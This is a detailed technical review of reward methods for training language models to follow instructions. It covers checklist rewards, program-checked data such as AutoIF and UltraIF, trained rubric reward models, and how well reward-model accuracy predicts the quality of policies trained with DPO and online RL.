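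The paper's example scores suggest a reason. The holistic judge gave 100 to five of the six responses shown, including the mangled Spanish translation. If it does this often, it can't rank the responses in many pairs, and the largest score gaps will come from uninformative pairs in which one response is gibberish. Six hand-picked responses are too few to confirm this pattern, which would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

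A checklist grades several qualities separately and chooses them to suit the instruction. The UltraFeedback ratings help to separate these two effects, because they also grade several qualities but use the same four for every instruction. On InFoBench, the result rose from 76.1% with one overall score to 80.0% with the four general ratings and 84.1% with a checklist. So about half of the checklist's advantage over the overall score might come from grading several qualities separately, and the other half from choosing criteria for each instruction. On IFEval, only the checklist did better than the overall score. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the general ratings did best of the three. These comparisons are only suggestive, since the UltraFeedback ratings also use a coarser scale.

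### How much the programs and the prompted judge contribute

The checklist reward scored 5 points higher than the holistic judge on FollowBench, but it also includes verifier programs, which the judge lacks. Without these programs, the checklist reward scored 73.8%, which is 3.5 points above the judge. The programs therefore account for the other 1.5 points.

The gain over the untrained policy is harder to divide between the prompted judge and the programs. Training with both raised the FollowBench score by 3.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the judge alone and 2.2 for the programs alone. The separate gains add up to more than 3.9, so they must partly overlap. Including the judge adds 1.7 points to the programs' gain, and including the programs adds 1.5 to the judge's. Averaging each component's gain alone with its gain as an addition attributes about 2 points to each.

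That is a surprisingly large share for programs that should cover few criteria. The prompt that requests the programs recommends deferring to a "human expert" 95% of the time, though in practice the AI judge grades those criteria. In one of the prompt's examples, code can check whether a text contains any Arabic by looking for characters in the Arabic ranges of Unicode. In another, code can't check whether a history course includes two mid-term exams and a final, because there are many valid ways to describe them.

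The two components affect each type of constraint differently. The table shows how much training changed FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate, in percentage points.

| Reward | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | +2.7 | +0.7 | −3.4 | −7.2 |
| ArmoRM | +2.0 | +2.0 | −6.3 | −1.6 |
| Checklist, programs only | +2.7 | +3.4 | +3.7 | −0.8 |
| Checklist, judge only | +8.7 | +4.0 | +1.9 | −4.8 |
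| Checklist, judge and programs | +4.0 | +3.4 | +1.9 | +6.4 |

The full checklist reward improved all four types, and content constraints account for about 40% of the total gain. Viswanathan and colleagues think that checklists encourage the policy to attend to the whole instruction. In one of their examples, the user asks what effect strong US economic data might have on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision, and adds that the answer should consider inflation. A fluent essay that omits inflation could easily score well with a reward model, but it would fail a checklist question about inflation.

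The explanation is plausible, and the large gain at five constraints supports it, but the evidence on content constraints is weak. The content scores are all multiples of 0.8, which implies 125 test instructions, so the gain of 6.4 points is eight more instructions. Those 125 are not independent, because the five levels share their starting instructions, leaving only about 25 different tasks. It is also unclear why the two components together improved content scores when each alone lowered them. The results for style, situation and format are more consistent, with all three checklist rewards improving all three types.

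### Starting from an untuned model

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, comparing checklist DPO with supervised fine-tuning on WildChat. Fine-tuning compares much more favourably with checklist DPO in this setting.

| Training | IFEval, mean | InFoBench | FollowBench, soft | FollowBench, hard | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 74.8 | 56.8 | 38.8 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
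| Fine-tuning on WildChat | 43.1 | 79.5 | 68.4 | 55.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Checklist DPO | 46.2 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 51.7 | 19.4 | 11.2 |
| Checklist DPO without programs | – | – | 70.2 | 55.3 | 23.1 | 11.0 |

On FollowBench's hard measure, fine-tuning beat checklist DPO by about 4 points on average. Checklist DPO scored higher with one constraint (70.6% against 65.4%) but much lower with five (28.3% against 40.3%). Without the verifier programs, checklist DPO nearly matched fine-tuning's average on the hard measure and beat it on the soft measure.

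DPO trains on the policy's own responses, which may explain the result. A base model will rarely write a response that meets five constraints, so both responses in a pair often fail, and the chosen one is only less bad. Fine-tuning instead gives the model complete examples to imitate. The instruction-trained policy already writes good responses some of the time, so it has more to gain from learning to distinguish them from worse ones.

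Fine-tuning more than halved the base model's Arena-Hard score. Checklist DPO left that score almost unchanged and beat fine-tuning on IFEval, but led by only 1 point on InFoBench. The usual practice is to fine-tune first and then use preference training. These results don't justify skipping the first step, and they don't include the combination on the base model.

### Rewards that rely only on programs

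A more radical alternative to a checklist graded by a language model is to use only requirements that code can check. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, describe the best-known system of this kind, AutoIF. It creates its training data in four steps:

1. People write seed instructions with one constraint each, and a language model rewrites them into many more.
2. The model writes several verifier programs and test cases for each instruction. A program survives only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right. A test case survives only if more than half of the programs handle it correctly.
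3. The model translates each surviving program back into an instruction. A second model compares this with the original, and the system drops the pair if they contradict each other.
4. The system attaches the constraints to real user requests and removes combinations that make no sense, such as a news article of no more than two words.

DPO can use a response that passes more than half of the programs as the chosen response and one that passes none as the rejected response. Once the programs exist, labelling new responses takes very little compute, so it is easy to repeat the process with samples from the latest policy. The cross-checks make these programs more reliable than the untested ones in the checklist system, but they can't catch a misunderstanding shared by most of the programs and test cases.

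AutoIF has limited coverage because it discards any instruction that it can't turn into code, which excludes most requirements about tone, relevance, accuracy or depth. For the instructions it keeps, the programs check only the added constraint, not whether the response answers the question well. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about today's weather and wants at least one word ending in "-ing". The response "Today's weather is sunny and the wind is blowing" passes, and a similar one without such a word fails. A model with no access to a forecast would have invented the weather in both responses, and the programs wouldn't detect this.

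An, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *UltraIF*, argue that handwritten, code-checkable constraints lead to narrow and repetitive instructions. They use a language model to split each real request into a simpler request and its constraints, and to write a yes/no question for each constraint. For "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books", one question is whether the response is in Shakespeare's tone, and a language model then answers it. They train a second model to add similar constraints, with matching questions, to other requests. UltraIF is therefore closer to a checklist reward than to AutoIF. The main difference from the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues is that UltraIF's questions cover constraints the system added, while the checklists cover the user's original request.

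Later papers make program-checked rewards look very weak. Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both list AutoIF and UltraIF in the same tables as the DPO results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AutoIF has a mean IFEval score of 57.2% and UltraIF has 77.3%, while on InFoBench they score 80.6% and 80.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 77.3% on IFEval without further training, so a reader could easily conclude that training with AutoIF lowers a policy's IFEval score by 20 points.

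That would be a mistake. Both rows match results in the UltraIF paper, where the starting point was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The AutoIF row is An and colleagues' own reimplementation with 10,000 examples, while the UltraIF row comes from fine-tuning on 175,000 examples and then using another 20,000 for iterative DPO. A fairer comparison from the same paper uses 10,000 fine-tuning examples for each system and the same 70-billion-parameter model to supervise:

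| Training data for the base Llama 3.1 8B | Examples | IFEval, mean | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations from ShareGPT | 10,000 | 54.3 | 81.6 |
| AutoIF | 10,000 | 57.2 | 80.6 |
| UltraIF | 10,000 | 61.4 | 81.9 |

UltraIF's lead on IFEval shrinks from 20 points to about 4. Even the smaller lead counts in UltraIF's favour, since IFEval consists entirely of code-checkable constraints and should suit AutoIF best. Dong and colleagues report much higher scores for their own larger models, with 88.0% for Qwen2-72B and 90.4% for Llama 3 70B. These scores use IFEval's loose instruction-level measure, the most lenient of the four. None of these numbers can be compared with the checklist results, because the models, data and amount of training all differ.

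Two other experiments keep the policy the same. In the CRPL experiments, DPO on AutoIF data improved Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench score by about 5 points, so program-checked data can help a model of this size. The programs-only version of the checklist reward uses the same WildChat instructions as the other methods in Viswanathan and colleagues' comparison. It beat Skywork, ArmoRM and the holistic judge on FollowBench, and came within 2 points of the full checklist reward. It also improved on style and situation constraints, which code can rarely check. This fits Dong and colleagues' claim that training on checkable instructions also improves performance on others, but responses that fail a program may be worse in general, and the policy could have learned from that difference instead.

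## Trained rubric reward models and their benchmark results

The checklist reward relies on a prompted 72-billion-parameter model that was not specifically trained to write or apply rubrics. Later systems replace it with two 8-billion-parameter models, one trained to generate rubrics and the other to judge responses against them. The smaller models take less compute to run, and developers can improve them with preference data.

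An overlapping group of researchers produced most of these systems. Tianci Liu and Haoyu Wang co-wrote the papers on Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM, RUBRIC-ARROW and ReVeR, and Ran Xu and Tony Yu co-wrote all but the ReVeR paper. The papers share training data and many rows of their results tables, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

### Fine-tuning the generator and the judge separately

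Rubric-RM, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, learns by imitating larger models. GPT-4.1 mini writes rubrics by contrasting better and worse responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite uses the rubrics to compare pairs. After filtering, two copies of Qwen3-8B learn to reproduce these outputs. The generator receives only the instruction $x$ and learns to predict the rubric $R$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by minimising

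$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(R_t \mid x, R_{<t})$$

The judge learns to predict the larger model's explanation and verdict in the same way. The two models train separately.

Liu and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on ten sets of test pairs. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% when prompted to write the rubric and judge the responses. Fine-tuning raised its average to 70.1%, close to the 71.3% averaged by the two larger models that supplied the training data. Taking a majority vote over five verdicts raised it further, to 73.0%. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter version reached 68.4%.

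Because Rubric-RM trains its rubric generator and judge separately, the judge learns from rubrics that GPT-4.1 mini wrote after seeing the responses, but in use it receives rubrics that a smaller model wrote without seeing them. *CDRRM* (2026), a similar system from a different group, avoids this mismatch by training the generator first and then using its rubrics to build the judge's training data.

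### Training both models on preference labels

Rubric-ARM starts with the same kind of fine-tuning, then trains both models by reinforcement learning. If $o$ is the judge's verdict and $o^*$ is the preference label, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[o = o^*]\big], \qquad r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x;\theta_r), \quad o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2, r;\theta_j)$$

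Here $\pi_r$ is the generator, $\pi_j$ is the judge, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. A rubric counts as good if it leads the judge to the right verdict, so the rubrics themselves need no labels.

Xu and colleagues don't update both models at once, because each would then be learning from a partner that keeps changing. They repeat this cycle three times, each time on a different part of the data:

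1. The generator writes one rubric for each instruction, and the system stores it.
2. GRPO trains the judge with these fixed rubrics. The judge earns a reward for a correct verdict and another for covering every criterion in the required format.
3. GRPO trains the generator while the judge stays fixed. Each sampled rubric earns 1 if the judge then picks the preferred response, and 0 if it doesn't.

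The judge goes first because an unreliable judge gives the generator misleading rewards. Xu and colleagues support this order with an analysis of the noise in the generator's updates. Let $p(r)$ be the chance that the judge is right when it uses rubric $r$, and let $u(r)$ be the gradient of the rubric's log-probability. The variance of a single-sample gradient estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\,\|u(r)\|^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u(r)\big)$$

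The first term comes from the judge's random errors and shrinks as $p(r)$ approaches 1. The second comes from differences between rubrics. When the judge trains on a fixed rubric, only the first term remains, so Xu and colleagues conclude that its updates are more stable. The proof assumes that the generator's gradients are large enough relative to the judge's, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The proof also doesn't show that the more stable phase should come first.

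In the experiment on training order, training the generator first lowered average ranking accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. Most of the drop came from one of the ten test sets, RewardBench 2's pairs on precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the other nine, the average fell by only 0.8 points, and generator-first training did better on four. Removing the format reward similarly lowered accuracy by 16 points on the same set and by an average of 0.6 points on the rest. So the order seems to matter for strict constraints, but the evidence for a general benefit is weak.

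Neither experiment tests whether the generator needs reinforcement learning. That would require comparing Rubric-ARM with a version that applies reinforcement learning only to the judge. The full system is 4.7 points more accurate than Rubric-RM and 3.5 points more accurate than the larger models that Rubric-RM imitates, but much of this improvement could come from better judging.

Rewarding any rubric that leads to the right verdict could also produce rubrics that suit the judge but describe the task poorly. There is little sign of this so far. In Liu and Wang's comparison with expert rubrics, Rubric-ARM had a slightly higher F1 than Rubric-RM on both general chat and instruction following.

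### Learning pointwise scores from pairwise labels

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same alternating approach to train a pointwise judge. This is harder because a preference label shows only which of two responses is better, not what score either should get.

Pointwise judging with yes/no criteria also produces many ties. When Jiang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 mini to write rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge, average accuracy was 71.3% with pairwise judging and 42.1% with pointwise judging. Ties probably explain much of the difference.

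RUBRIC-ARROW reduces ties by using the judge's confidence. For each criterion $k$, the judge writes "true" or "false", and the system reads the probabilities it assigned to the two words. The score is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,\big(p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}\big)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is 3 for a hard rule and 1 for a principle. Suppose two answers to the hotel request meet all three hard rules, and the judge is certain of this. It also marks both summaries "true", but with probabilities of 95% and 60%. Plain true/false grading would give both answers full marks. Here the scores are $(9 + 0.9)/10 = 0.99$ and $(9 + 0.2)/10 = 0.92$. Unlike in ReVeR's formula, enough principles can outweigh a hard rule. If the judge is certain of every grade, a response that breaks one hard rule still wins if it meets four principles that the other response fails.

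The benefit of using probabilities varies between test sets. On 488 pairs from InFoBench, true/false grading ranked 312 correctly and tied on 140, so breaking ties by coin flip would give about 382 correct. Probability scores ranked 408 correctly. On the 444 IFBench pairs, true/false grading with ties broken by coin flip would give about 312 correct, and probability scores ranked 315 correctly. In DPO, a developer can discard tied pairs, which reduces the amount of training data but doesn't create wrong labels.

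Before reinforcement learning, both models go through fine-tuning, with GPT-5-mini supplying the judge's true/false labels. The judge then grades each response in a labelled pair $n$ times. Each grading of the preferred response earns a reward if its score is above the other response's average, and each grading of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the preferred response's average. Comparing with an average reduces noise. If the true gap between the responses is $\Delta$ and the scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a correct comparison is

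$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\Delta = \sigma$, this is 76% with one grading per response and 81% with three, and it can't exceed 84%.

A sampled rubric receives a reward of 1 if the preferred response scores higher with it, and −1 otherwise. If the successful rubrics average at least five criteria, the shortest one receives 1.1. Without this bonus for brevity, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 72.3%.

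Reinforcement learning raised RUBRIC-ARROW's average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.1%. That is 1.4 points above the 71.7% that Jiang and colleagues' table gives for RIFL, a rubric system that He and colleagues introduced in 2025. Jiang and colleagues instead describe a 3-point lead over Rubric-RM, which they call the strongest rubric baseline. They also leave out Rubric-ARM, which averaged 74.8% on the same ten test sets, even though six of the eight authors worked on it. RUBRIC-ARROW's advantage is that it can score a single response, not that it ranks pairs more accurately.

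RUBRIC-ARROW's scores also seem to remain more reliable when choosing among many responses. Jiang and colleagues used several rewards to pick the best of $N$ responses to 100 prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. With Rubric-RM and Skywork, the quality of the selected response started to fall once $N$ exceeded 8, probably because a larger pool contains more responses that the reward overrates. With RUBRIC-ARROW, quality stayed close to that of the best available response. This matters for DPO when the preferred response in a training pair is the highest-scoring of many.

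### Results after one round of DPO

The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after one round of DPO with each reward. All scores are percentages except those for WildBench, which has its own scale. Scores in brackets are adjusted for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval. Where InFoBench has two scores, the second is from Liu and colleagues' own evaluation. IFBench here is the 300-prompt benchmark for policies.

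| Reward | IFEval, mean | InFoBench | IFBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 / 76.0 | 28.2 | 51.3 (42.8) | 33.5 (36.2) | 48.7 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 / 81.5 | 28.2 | 54.6 (48.4) | 36.2 (37.1) | 50.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 30.3 | 52.9 (53.1) | 47.0 (41.3) | 53.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | – | 57.8 (59.5) | 47.1 (42.5) | 53.7 |
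| RUBRIC-ARROW before RL | 78.0 | 82.3 | – | 52.6 (54.3) | 40.7 (42.1) | 51.8 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 80.7 | 83.6 | 37.4 | 53.5 (54.3) | 49.1 (45.7) | 53.6 |

IFEval scores improve steadily but only slightly from Rubric-RM to Rubric-ARM to RUBRIC-ARROW. On the strict prompt-level measure, the three policies follow 8, 19 and 17 more of the 541 prompts than the untrained policy. RUBRIC-ARROW is two prompts behind Rubric-ARM on this measure, which is a negligible difference.

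Length-controlled AlpacaEval scores also improve across the series, from 41.3% to 42.5% to 45.7%. Rubric-RM's raw gain of 13.5 points shrinks to 5.1 after the length adjustment, so longer responses account for much of the raw gain. Rubric-RM's adjusted score is about the same as the 41.5% that Viswanathan and colleagues got with the scalar reward model Skywork.

The largest improvement within the series is on IFBench, where RUBRIC-ARROW scores 7 points above Rubric-RM. Rubric-ARM's policy reached 35.4% after several rounds of DPO. However, IFBench scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Liu and Wang measured the untrained policy at 33.7%, higher than Rubric-RM's score after training. The 7-point gap between the two papers is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it appears.

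The three newer systems show no clear improvement over the original checklist reward on InFoBench. Its published score of 84.1% is above all three, but Liu and colleagues' own figure for it, 81.5%, is below them. The newer systems differ from one another by at most 0.7 points, or about 16 of the 2,250 questions. Their WildBench scores are also almost identical, each about 5 points above the untrained policy.

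On Arena-Hard, Rubric-ARM did best and RUBRIC-ARROW was only slightly ahead of Rubric-RM. The seemingly very large style-adjusted gains depend on a score for the untrained policy that Liu and colleagues copied from the checklist paper. In Liu and Wang's later evaluation, the untrained policy scored 52.9%, or 53.1% after adjusting for style. Liu and colleagues reported the same two scores for the policy trained with Rubric-RM, so Rubric-RM may not have improved performance on this benchmark.

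The DPO settings also differed between papers. Rubric-RM's run used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, while Rubric-ARM's and RUBRIC-ARROW's used $8 \times 10^{-7}$. All three added a likelihood term for the chosen response, with weights of 0.1 for Rubric-RM, 0.2 for Rubric-ARM and 0.3 for RUBRIC-ARROW. The higher learning rate could explain part of Rubric-ARM's lead over Rubric-RM. When Liu and Wang trained a policy with each of these two rewards under the same set-up, the average scores differed by only 0.4 points.

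Comparing RUBRIC-ARROW before and after reinforcement learning is more reliable, because both results come from the same paper and the generator and judge keep the same design. Training the reward model with reinforcement learning raised the policy's scores by 2.7 points on IFEval, 1.3 on InFoBench, 3.6 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 1.8 on WildBench. Its style-adjusted Arena-Hard score didn't change. This is reasonable evidence that training the generator and judge on preference labels makes the reward more useful for DPO, though it doesn't separate the two models' contributions.

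Rubric-RM has also been tried on medicine, where the policy's gain was small. Liu and colleagues trained a version on scientific data and used it to label pairs for DPO, which raised the policy's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8. Labels from the scalar reward model ArmoRM and from RM-R1-7B, a judge that reasons without a separate rubric generator, produced about half that gain, with scores of 22.5 and 22.7 respectively. Reward accuracy on HealthBench comparisons improved much more, from 51.8% for prompted Qwen3-8B to 68.3% for Rubric-RM.

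### Running costs

Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW are much faster than Rubric-RM, although all three use two models of the same size. For 100 prompts, Xu and colleagues measured 33.5 seconds for Rubric-ARM and 105 seconds for Rubric-RM, which Liu and colleagues had timed at 131 seconds. RUBRIC-ARROW took 28 seconds for 100 samples, but if each sample was a single response, comparing 100 pairs would take up to twice as long.

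Xu and colleagues attribute Rubric-ARM's speed to shorter rubrics. In their Nextcloud example, Rubric-RM wrote 12 criteria and Rubric-ARM wrote 8. That difference alone is unlikely to make the system three times faster. Reinforcement learning may also have taught the judge to write shorter explanations, since training capped its output at 1,024 tokens.

Rubric-ARM takes 33.5 seconds per 100 prompts. At that speed, it could label the 130,000 pairs in the checklist experiments in about 12 hours, or less than 24 if it judged every pair in both orders, compared with 92 hours for the checklist judge. The comparison is rough because the hardware may differ, and it excludes the compute needed to train the generator and judge.

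The number of responses per instruction also affects which system takes less compute. To find the best and worst of eight responses, RUBRIC-ARROW grades each response once, while a pairwise judge needs at least 10 comparisons, or 20 if it judges each pair in both orders. With only two responses, a pairwise judge needs one comparison, or two in both orders, and a pointwise judge like RUBRIC-ARROW needs two gradings.

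## Whether a reward that ranks responses better trains a better model

Developers often choose a reward by its ranking accuracy, because measuring accuracy takes far less compute than training a policy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* casts doubt on this practice. Viswanathan and colleagues tested their rewards on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each reward ranked correctly.

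| Reward | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklists | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

Skywork is the most accurate in all three categories, but the policy trained on checklist labels followed constraints better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch the "proxy gap".

The contradiction is weaker than it looks. Skywork's policy did best on AlpacaEval, so RewardBench was a reasonable guide to general quality. Checklists probably do badly on safety because they reward doing what the user asked, even when the model should refuse. Viswanathan and colleagues had removed toxic conversations from the training data, so that weakness would rarely have affected their preference labels. They also looked at sample responses when writing the training checklists, but not when writing the RewardBench ones.

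### Accuracy on explicit constraints

A high RewardBench score is weak evidence that a reward can detect a broken constraint. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly with 160 prompts, each including one constraint that code can check, such as avoiding the letter "u". The reward has to pick the only one of four responses that meets the constraint. All four come from the same model, so they tend to be similar in general quality. Skywork was right 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the benchmark's safety questions, which also have four options, it scored 94.2%.

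Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found much the same with pairs of responses to IFEval prompts. Each pair came from a single model, and only one response was correct. Skywork picked the correct one 54% of the time and ArmoRM 58%, compared with 52% for a baseline that uses only length.

DPO on a policy's own samples uses pairs like these. If Skywork is close to guessing on them, that would explain why the policy didn't learn to follow constraints from its labels. The most likely explanation for most of the puzzle seems to be that checklists are more accurate on such pairs, but this is unproven because neither study tested checklist rewards.

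### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Benchmark pairs usually come from a variety of other models, and some contain errors that researchers introduced on purpose. A reward can learn to recognise those differences without being able to rank two similar responses from one policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from Pythia-2.8B, the policy they planned to train, and pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' responses.

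| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2 | 58.7 |
| 25% | 75.4 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 75.8 | 64.0 |
| 75% | 73.2 | 65.6 |
| 100% | 63.0 | 66.0 |

Of the five reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on other models' responses has the lowest accuracy on the policy's own. A developer who chose between them by their accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs would pick the worst one for labelling DPO data.

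Accuracy, even on the right pairs, doesn't measure what kind of errors a reward makes. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 pairs, and the better response is the longer one in exactly half of them. Two rewards are both 80% accurate. The first makes its 200 errors at random, so it still chooses the longer response in about 500 pairs, and DPO doesn't push the policy towards longer responses. The second makes all its errors by ranking a longer, worse response above a shorter, better one. It chooses the longer response in 700 pairs, so DPO will teach the policy to write more.

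In *R-Align* (2026), two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, performed similarly on three reward benchmarks but produced very different policies in online training. Each provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B saw its average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapse. The drop would probably be smaller in DPO with a fixed set of pairs.

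### A test with DPO and human votes

Frick and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for DPO. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored every response with each of nine reward models. For each reward model, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one, with the same rank for every reward model. They trained one policy on each reward model's pairs and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The votes determine each policy's rating.

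| Reward used for DPO | Arena rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (before training) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B version | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B version | 1173 | 1163–1182 |

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, also used in the checklist experiments, was near the top of RewardBench, but DPO with its labels didn't improve users' ratings of the policy. Across the nine rewards, those ranked higher on RewardBench tended to produce slightly worse policies. A reward's accuracy on real users' preferences predicted the ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.77.

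This is evidence against relying on RewardBench, but not against ranking accuracy in general. The 0.77 correlation is uncertain because it comes from nine policies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95, and because Frick and colleagues compared many measures before singling out accuracy. The votes also reflect general preference, so the experiment doesn't show which rewards best teach a model to follow constraints.

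### Findings that apply to online training

Most other research on this question uses online training, where the size of the reward matters as well as the order. Razin and colleagues prove that an online policy learns slowly if the reward barely separates its typical responses. They measure separation by the variance of the reward, which equals half the average squared gap between two sampled responses:

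$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$. If every gap between rewards shrinks to a tenth of its size, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and this minimum time grows by a factor of about 4.6. In experiments, a reward with perfect accuracy but compressed gaps trained a worse policy than several less accurate rewards did. In longer runs, however, true quality stopped rising sooner with less accurate rewards and sometimes fell.

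The variance result doesn't directly apply to DPO, because DPO uses only the order of the scores. Small gaps between scores can still be a problem in offline training if a noisy judge reverses more pairs or a fixed threshold discards too many of them.

Malik and colleagues trained 17 policies online with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another reinforcement learning method. All started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows five of the reward models. The best-of-16 column gives the average score on a different set of tasks when the reward model picks one of 16 responses and the policy is not trained.

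| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, strong | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, medium | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, weaker | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Training with a very inaccurate reward model ruined the policy. Between 49.8 and 68.5, the reward model's accuracy made almost no difference, as long as it was built from the same model as the policy and trained on similar prompts. The most accurate reward model, which was built from a different model, barely improved the policy.

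There is little sign that shared origins matter as much for DPO. They could have helped the checklist reward too, since its judge and policy are both Qwen2.5 models, while Skywork is built on Gemma and ArmoRM on Llama. But the holistic judge was the same Qwen model, and training on its labels made the policy worse. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, the Llama-based Skywork model shared the policy's origins and still did worse than InternLM2.

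Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, April 2026) tested whether a better measure of reward model accuracy would predict the results of online training. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each, repeating every run three times. Their adjusted measure ignores a ranking error if the wrongly preferred response still scores below the policy's average, because online training would discourage that response anyway. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The main experiments measured true quality by ArmoRM's score, which is a poor stand-in for following constraints, though other quality measures gave similar results.

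An error that is harmless in online training can still matter in DPO. If a developer samples only two responses and both are bad, a wrong label trains the policy towards the worse one, however low its score.

Shang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified policy, that some reward errors can help. Scoring a mediocre response too low can speed up training by keeping the policy from settling on that response. They found the same risk of settling when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each sometimes led the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught both. The half credit was an error that held training back, since a correct response had to meet both constraints. In other cases partial credit worked better. All-or-nothing scoring has a further drawback for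 DPO, because two responses that both fail would tie and provide no preference pair.

### ReVeR's accuracy and its policies

Liu and Wang measured ranking accuracy and policy quality for ReVeR before and after they trained its rubric generator with reinforcement learning. Four of their eleven test sets cover instruction following, and averaging those four separately from the other seven greatly changes the comparison.

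| Reward | Four instruction-following sets | Seven other sets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 50.4 | 74.7 | 65.8 |
| Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
| Rubric-ARM | 57.3 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| ReVeR | 66.9 | 68.8 | 68.1 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 69.2 | 69.1 |

ReVeR's lead comes entirely from instruction following. On the other sets, Rubric-ARM and the much larger RRM-32B are more accurate.

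Training the generator raised ReVeR's overall accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the DPO policy's average score fell from 57.9 to 57.4. Liu and Wang argue that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily give a better policy, but their evidence comes from online training, where the more accurate Rubric-ARM produced a worse policy than Rubric-RM. The drop under DPO is too small to support the same point, because they trained each policy only once. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, Liu and Wang would need about eight runs per reward for a 0.5-point gap to reach two standard errors.

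The gap in the four-benchmark average also comes from one benchmark, MulDimIF, where the later policy was 2.2 points worse, a difference of about 26 of its 1,200 prompts. The two policies are level on the other three benchmarks combined. With GRPO, the order reversed, and the reward with the retrained generator gave the better policy by 0.8 points.

The accuracy gain is also doubtful, because Liu and Wang count ties as errors and the retrained generator produces fewer of them. On RubricBench's instruction-following pairs, ties fell from 4.1% to 1.4% while accuracy rose from 61.0% to 62.1%. If ties get half credit, as they would on average if broken by a coin flip, accuracy instead falls from 63.1% to 62.8%. When Liu and Wang averaged five judgments per response, which also breaks most ties, the overall gap shrank to 0.3 points.

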